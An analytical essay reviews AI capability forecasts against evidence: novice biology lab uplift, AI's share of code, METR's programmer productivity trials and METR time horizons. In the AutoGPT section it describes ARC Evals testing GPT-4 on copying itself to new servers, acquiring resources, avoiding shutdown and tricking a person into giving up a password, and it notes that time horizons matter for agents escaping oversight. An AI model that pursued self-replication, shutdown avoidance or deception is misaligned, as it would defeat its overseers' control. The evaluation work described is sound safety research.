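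These results don't show that superforecasters understand AI in biology better than biologists do. In the first study, superforecasters too had expected AI to take until about 2030 to reach the capabilities in question. Someone who always expects little from AI would predict the test result too late and come fairly close on the trial, without any insight into either. The superforecasters' prediction of 8% for the group without AI does count in their favour, because general scepticism about AI cannot explain it.

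The trial changed opinions about risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These people made their first forecasts after o3's score was public, but their median matched the 0.3% baseline from experts in the earlier study, not the 1.5% those experts had forecast if an AI achieved such a score. The comparison is loose, because the two samples differ and the later survey used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Still, people seem to react less to an actual test result than they predict they will.

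### Why a high score led to so little help

Both errors can be real because answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. The Virology Capabilities Test gives the model a clear description of the problem, written by an expert in the right technical terms. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, describe them, judge whether the model's answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. The beginner may still fail at this even if the model is excellent at answering questions.

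A second trial from early 2026, which *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses together with Active Site's, helps to separate these steps. Its participants were also novices, but they worked at a computer, answering sets of questions that included the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, but less accurate than the models alone. So novices could get a good deal of the models' knowledge out of them when answering questions, though not all of it. The much smaller benefit in the laboratory must have further causes.

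One is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models badly, though the evidence for this is thin. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although more than two-thirds of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test come with one. This resembles underelicitation in a capability evaluation, except that here the users failed to get the model's best performance. But on the cell task, where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used AI more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed.

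Researchers found another cause only when they read the conversations. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis of the DNA assembly task by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. This is computer work, so AI should have been good at it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

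But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given participants bad advice.

The 41% probably overstates how well the average beginner would do, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so might also have been better at the manual work. Even so, the recount weakens the popular interpretation that the AI gave good advice and the novices failed only at the manual work, because the models often gave poor advice on this task. The Virology Capabilities Test would not have revealed this weakness, because it excludes this kind of general molecular biology.

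### What the trial leaves open in late 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled their participants, and that these models cope better with badly written questions. Scores on the original test have also kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts are less likely to explain its high score. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, and it tested this version of the model with OpenAI's biological filters off, so an ordinary user would get less help.

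Better advice should help beginners more, but we can only guess how much until someone runs the trial again. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still say only that future studies could find a larger effect. Other evidence from laboratories is mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. However, those researchers are trained scientists, who have less to learn than novices.

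Hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assumed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. One of Active Site's results supports their argument. Among beginners with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, a task thought to be difficult without a teacher. The organisers had expected far fewer to succeed. The other two core tasks point the other way, since fewer than one in five people in either group completed each one.

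The trial was meant to address only part of the question of biological risk. Active Site made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by not requiring participants to join the tasks into one continuous project, though the eight-week limit made success harder. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), points out that the trial tested only the threat from untrained people working alone, and that AI might help a team of experts in ways that only a much harder study could detect. The organiser also thinks such trials could understate what AI makes possible, since users and toolmakers may need months to learn how to get the most from a new model.

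Trials are also slow. Four new leading models came out during this trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. That is quick by medical standards. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial covered a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Cost need not prevent regular trials. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and its author argues for running such trials about every six months.

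While models did worse than experts on biology tests, a company could simply cite the scores as evidence that the danger had not arrived. A score of 61% no longer supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the danger has arrived either.

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. The forecasters had seen the 2025 results and predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The low completion rate had just surprised them, and their new forecasts were cautious. If the models' bad advice was a large part of the problem in 2025, these forecasts may be too low.

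## Code generation: the 90% forecast and the trial of programmers' speed

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Answering a question about jobs, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

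Amodei expected that, at least for a while, programmers would still decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that they would become more productive. The forecast matters for dangerous capabilities because AI companies depend on software, and an AI that does their programming might help them build its successors too fast for anyone to oversee.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. The six months ran out in September 2025. A little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt collected Amodei's later statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In September Amodei put Claude's share of the code at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". He then told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic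 and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Many readers will have missed that qualification, because headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* made the stronger claim.

### Whose code, and how to count it

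Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into code that its staff share or that it ships. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If single-use scripts are also counted, the share for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, so Amodei could defend a version of his claim. But most people would take the claim to be about code the company keeps, and by that measure the forecast had failed.

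The 50% figure was an informed guess, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Greenblatt had also predicted that the forecast would fail, and so had a small stake in finding that it did. Anthropic could settle the matter, and Greenblatt urged it to publish the actual number and its method of counting.

The company has since done part of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. May 2026 was 14 months after the forecast, and "more than 80%" does not establish that the share had reached 90%. Amodei was right about the direction, but his forecast for his own company was at least several months too early. Greenblatt expected 90% to take nine to fifteen months, which may also have been slightly too soon.

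The forecast looks worse if "the code" means everyone's code, although other AI developers have reported shares close to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* covers Google's announcements, and *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a figure from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. For programmers in general, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) and Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, report surveys by Sonar and JetBrains, which sell tools to programmers. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* gives more weight to an analysis of 4.2 million developers because it measured the code directly.

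| Whose code | What the figure counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude authored | over 80% (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Code that its models authored or co-authored | about 80% (April 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 25% (October 2024), 50% (autumn 2025), 75% (April 2026) |
| JetBrains survey | New code that AI generated | 47% (2026) |
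| Sonar survey of 1,149 professionals | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by their own estimate | 42% (2025) |
| 4.2 million developers | Production code that AI authored | 26.9% (November 2025 to February 2026) |

Sonar's figure includes code that a person wrote with substantial help from AI, so it should be higher than a count of lines that AI wrote alone. Individual programmers can be far above any of these averages. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had announced that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. By June, the period had reached eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. In early 2026, someone could therefore truthfully put AI's share of code at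 27% or at 100%, depending on which code they counted.

Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry in late 2026, as EconoTimes pointed out in October. The direct measurement had risen from 22% to 26.9% in one quarter. If it had kept rising by five points a quarter, it would have passed 40% by November 2026, not far below the JetBrains figure. A reasonable guess is that AI now writes a little under half of new code in general and at least three-quarters at the leading AI companies. If Amodei meant all code, his forecast is still wrong more than a year after its deadline.

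### Why a high share need not mean faster work

AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. METR researcher Kwa (2026) compared code that ten programmers wrote with and without AI in early 2025. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The central estimate, which Kwa calls sketchy, was 1.83. At that ratio, an AI that did half of the work would write 65% of the lines ($1.83 / 2.83$).

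People also ask AI for code that they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a complete reworking of its statistics for one check. Such code may be useful, but it raises AI's share of code much faster than the value of what people produce.

Estimates of the benefit therefore differ widely, even among people who agree on the share. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Amodei said teams at Anthropic had become roughly ten times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that even a true 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Finding out which estimate is closer requires timing the work, because counting lines of code doesn't measure productivity.

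### METR's trial of 2025

METR had done this a few months earlier, in a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped. One reported that programmers finished 56% faster, but the task was to build a very basic web server, which had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Others studied real work but measured output in lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done.

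Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by fixing the tasks in advance. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix, broke up any likely to take more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

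On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and earned $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

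$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the programmer's advance estimate of the time needed without AI. The percentage change due to AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including the advance estimate makes the result more precise, because it indicates how hard a task is and predicts the actual time well. It also corrects for the AI group having received slightly harder tasks by chance. A simple comparison of average times shows a slowdown of 34%, compared with 19% from the equation.

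| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less |

The most surprising result is that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A programmer who believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmers logged their own working time, so they presumably misjudged how long they would have needed without AI, which nobody can observe for a task already done.

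The programmers' predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

The programmers worked more slowly with AI, even though the rules allowed them to stop using it whenever it slowed them down. Overoptimism may explain this, because people who think a tool is helping will keep using it. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller part of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify AI code. One described wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing it by hand.

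### Objections to the trial

Many programmers thought the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% of participants had used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025) suspected that the trial had mainly measured how hard it is to learn to program with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* noted that the one participant with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor had been much faster with AI, but warned against relying on a single person.

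Becker and colleagues had looked for an effect of experience with the tool. Participants who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. After publication, a second participant reported having in fact started with more than 100 hours of Cursor experience. This participant had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the most experienced group reduced that group's time saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

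This is a good answer to the claim that a few weeks of practice would have reversed the result, but two people are too few to settle whether some people become very good with AI after hundreds of hours. If learning does take that long, the outside experts failed to account for it, because they had been told how many participants had experience with AI tools and still predicted large time savings.

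A related complaint is that the tools made too little use of the models, which were among the best available. Ordinary use of Cursor had them generate only a few thousand tokens at a time, and Becker and colleagues accept that more attempts or better prompting might have produced a speedup. They also had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own, while leaving out tests and documentation or ignoring the project's style. So the model could do much of the programming, but an expert with high standards still had to finish the job, and the capability did not produce a speedup.

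The participants also knew their projects unusually well. They had contributed to them for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues treat this familiarity as a cause of the slowdown, and their data support them, since AI slowed people down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They say that the trial does not show AI slowing down most programmers, and that AI might speed up work on a small new project or unfamiliar code. Still, senior engineers at an AI company also work on large bodies of code that they know well, so this group may be more informative than beginners building a website about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

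Sixteen people is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so it only just excludes no effect, and one alternative calculation gives a somewhat wider range. The result was nearly the same when the analysis used the length of the screen recordings instead of the reported times, or included only people who had finished all their tasks. I think the slowdown is likely but not certain. The evidence against the predicted savings of 24% to 39% is much stronger, because those savings lie far outside the interval.

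People who rely heavily on AI might also have declined to take part, since they would have to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment in 2025, but after the trial one participant said they would probably not join another for that reason.

### The follow-up and the people missing from it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

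Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows a speedup on its own. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. If the two trials are treated as independent, the gap between a 19% slowdown and an 18% speedup is a little over two standard errors, which chance would not often produce. This check is rough because ten people were in both trials, and they may differ from the six who did not return.

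But METR did not trust these numbers, because the trial had lost the people and tasks for which AI probably mattered most. More programmers now said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

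A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% on them. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. On the full list, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the programmer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial finds a saving of 10%, however carefully researchers assign those tasks to be done with or without AI.

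Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest manual tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look quicker than it is. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, so the refusals do not reflect enthusiasm for AI alone. People who used several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

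For these reasons METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. That argument assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where programmers expect it to, and the first trial had just shown that their expectations could be badly wrong. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall and about 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions therefore seem to have carried some information, at least by late 2025. A 12% saving is far from the tenfold gain in the quotation, though the programmers may have kept the most extreme cases out of the data.

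In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed programmers up. That is probably true, but the conclusion rests on conversations with participants as well as on the measured times. In its fuller account, METR calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

### What users noticed before the trial could measure it

By January 2026 many programmers thought that coding agents had become much more useful. Nolan's article compares the excitement about Claude Code to the arrival of ChatGPT. METR's new trial had been running since August, but its results did not appear until 24 February and came with a warning not to rely on them, so there was still no trustworthy measurement.

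Programmers' enthusiasm alone should not have persuaded anyone that AI was speeding up their work. Programmers were enthusiastic in early 2025 too, when AI was slowing METR's participants down, and 69% of those participants kept using Cursor after the trial. Some of them found that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to like a tool even if it saves no time. Someone who always says that AI speeds up programming would have been wrong in early 2025 and right a year later, without having noticed any change.

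The change in programmers' behaviour deserved attention. In early 2025 METR could find experienced programmers willing to give up AI on half of their tasks. Later in the year this had become difficult, and some of the reluctance came from people who had taken part the first time. One of them wrote "I'm torn", because they wanted to help with the research but also liked using AI. The lower pay makes the two periods harder to compare, but it does not explain why people who had already accepted $50 an hour withheld particular tasks.

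The first trial also gives a crude way to discount the speedups people report. Its participants believed that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. Kwa cites a METR survey in which engineers and researchers reported an average speedup of around two. Dividing by 1.5 leaves a speedup of about 1.3. That is not a reliable estimate, because the size of the error may well have changed since 2025. But a reported doubling would still leave some speedup after correcting for an error as large as the first trial's, whereas the 20% saving that programmers reported in 2025 was actually a slowdown.

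METR (2026) also tried a method that does not require anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each record, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

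The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The records leave out everything people did without Claude Code and include work they would not otherwise have done. The model's time estimates tended to be longer than people's, and the model had been checked against only 34 human estimates. In this case, when METR asked several staff members how much faster they had been, each gave an answer below the central estimate for that person.

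Even a correct figure for coding speed is a poor guide to productivity across the whole job. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. It puts the total benefit at 2.5 times, assuming the extra code is as valuable as the code the person would have written at normal speed. If each piece of code still needs the same amount of meeting time, what used to be a day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the benefit is only 1.6 times.

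Something similar seems to happen in companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but not all of the gain turned into more software. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks the changes. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. A programmer who feels much faster may therefore be right, even if the company's output rises much less.

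METR has proposed several replacements for its trial. Giving all programmers the same tasks would stop them from holding back the ones that suit AI, but it would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove the choice between tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade some of them to join.

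Future trials will also have to allow for people who run several agents at once. In METR's records, the person with the largest estimated time saving had more than two main agents running on average, while the others mostly worked with one. The 2025 trial measured how long a programmer took on each task, which was sensible when the programmer had to supervise the AI throughout. By the end of that year, some users had found they could hand over a task and start another, and timing tasks one at a time misses much of that benefit.

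## How long AI agents can work alone

Once a programmer can hand over a whole task and start on another, it matters how large a task the AI can finish without help. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Evaluators watch the time horizon because an agent that can finish long projects alone could do AI research, or copy itself from computer to computer, with little human oversight. It has also become one of the best-known numbers in AI, but many people misread it as the number of hours an AI can keep working.

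### How METR computes a time horizon

The calculation starts with a suite of tasks. The version METR adopted in January 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The easiest take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, making a four-wheeled robot follow a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip, takes about 30 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). A program scores every answer.

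METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had too few usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

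The model attempts each task about six times, using a scaffold that METR chose by testing on separate practice tasks. Staff check the runs for cheating and for signs that the model ran out of tokens, then correct the scores. The whole process takes one to two weeks or more per model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

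$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, which gives a shorter horizon, $t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$.

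In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which put its success rate at 50% on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks that take 25 minutes. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.57, so the odds of success shrink by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. By this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

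Both readings come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the 80% horizon, even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so the success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of two-hour task every week may therefore find it either almost perfectly reliable or useless.

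### Runs of seven and thirty hours

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited a report from a customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, that the model had spent seven hours reworking open-source code on its own. In September, Anthropic said it had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR's estimates were 86 minutes for Opus 4 and about two hours for Sonnet 4.5.

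These figures are compatible because the companies reported how long the software ran, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A successful seven-hour run at three times human speed would replace 21 hours of human work, far more than the model's horizon, but a failed run of any length would replace none.

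A company can also choose to report only its most impressive run, while a time horizon is based on every attempt, including the failures. Some long jobs also consist of many short ones. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Reworking a large body of code can be like this if most of the changes are small and similar.

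Earlier agents tended to get stuck or lose track of the task, so an agent that is still making useful changes after seven hours has overcome a real weakness. But comparing that run with a time horizon requires knowing how long a person would have taken to produce the same result and how many similar runs failed.

### AutoGPT and the first test of GPT-4's autonomy

In the spring of 2023, people were already mistaking an AI agent's ability to keep running for an ability to do useful work. At the end of March, a programmer released AutoGPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 give itself instructions in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the model divided it into steps, searched the web, wrote files and decided what to do next. Within weeks AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and enthusiasts predicted that AI would soon run whole businesses unattended.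 AutoGPT could run for as long as the user was willing to pay, but it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal.

Two weeks before AutoGPT appeared, OpenAI had published the result of a test by ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. The team had investigated whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. It tested GPT-4 on parts of the problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server and tricking a particular person into giving up a password, and concluded that the model was ineffective at sustaining itself in this way.

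GPT-4 failed that test, but the test was fairly weak because ARC Evals had an early version of the model and did no extra training to improve its performance. Later measurements still support the conclusion. METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at roughly four minutes, and the tasks needed to survive on the internet without help would take a skilled person far longer than that.

The enthusiasts were wrong about GPT-4 but had a good idea of how later agents would work. AutoGPT was a scaffold in which a model plans, acts, looks at the result and tries again, and modern coding agents work in much the same way. The design became useful once models could do more than a few minutes' work without a serious mistake.

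### GPT-5 disappoints while the trend holds

Opinion shifted the other way when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap and called the model a disappointment. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that a series of earlier models had shocked the world, ending with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, and described most of what had come since GPT-4 as incremental updates. One reader, commenting on tdo's post of the METR figures, took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress whose curve reached four hours by the end of the year.

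METR's figures, however, show no slowdown. The 50% horizon rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released four months later. At that pace it would double about every six and a half months, slightly faster than the seven months that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found for 2019 to 2025. Four months of growth at this rate is unexciting, but GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

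In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt accepted that the trend had held but concluded that powerful AI was further away than he had thought. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had thought companies might reach eight-hour horizons by August by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a computer rewards success. Companies had expanded it, and no large jump had followed. Part of the 2025 speedup might also have been a one-time jump with o3.

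Greenblatt therefore cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and the probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt compared the measurement with a specific earlier expectation, which was more careful than calling GPT-5 a failure. He also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years or so, which anyone could check.

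The length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has so far grown faster than Greenblatt expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Greenblatt had calculated that doubling times would need to average 96 days for models to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which he thought unlikely. The observed doubling time is much closer to 96 days than to 170. In this case the disappointment misled a careful forecaster as well as casual ones.

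METR's earlier measurement of GPT-5 may have been too low. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the model rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long the best AI model's horizon would be by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Cotra revised the forecast seven weeks later.

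In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gets such intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and runs at random and fitting the curve again. To find where a model's success falls to half, the suite has to include plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. (METR corrected an error in its analysis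 in early March.)

Cotra knew all this and advised against taking the number literally. The revision also rested on demonstrations in which agents had written a web browser and a compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each have taken a person weeks or months. But these projects had unusually exact specifications, and Cotra accepted that METR's tasks were less precisely specified.

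By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much harder tasks and found that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeated a more generous description, "about a work week", though a 40-hour week would be about 50% longer than 27 hours.

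At face value, Cotra's January median was almost exactly right and the March guess was nearly four times too high. But the suite had changed in between, and METR's previous change of suite shows how much that can matter. These are its estimates for models it scored on both versions:

| Model | Suite of March 2025 | Suite of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
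| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Progress also looked faster with the new suite, as the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The same problem makes it unsafe to compare February's 12 hours directly with November's 27. If both numbers were on the same scale, horizons would have taken roughly seven months to double, about twice as long as the 3.6 months in the update. Working backwards from 27 hours at METR's rate gives a model released in February a horizon of about five to seven hours, near the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either February's estimate was too high by chance, or the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, and both could easily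 be true.

The March guess was probably too high, even on the old scale. For it to be right, the new suite would have to shorten time horizons almost fourfold, and the largest change for any model in January was a factor of 2.4, for a later version of GPT-4. Still, nobody can rule the guess out without running the same models on both suites. The January forecast looks good on the evidence available. Another six weeks of growth at METR's rate would bring the figure to about 35 hours by the end of the year, which is still inside Cotra's original range.

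### Is the trend real, and are the hours?

METR's critics have mostly questioned its statistics or its tasks. On the statistics, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated how long the tasks take people in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a failure after six hours may mean that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

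The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The rate would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this. METR has a related worry about its January suite, in which people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

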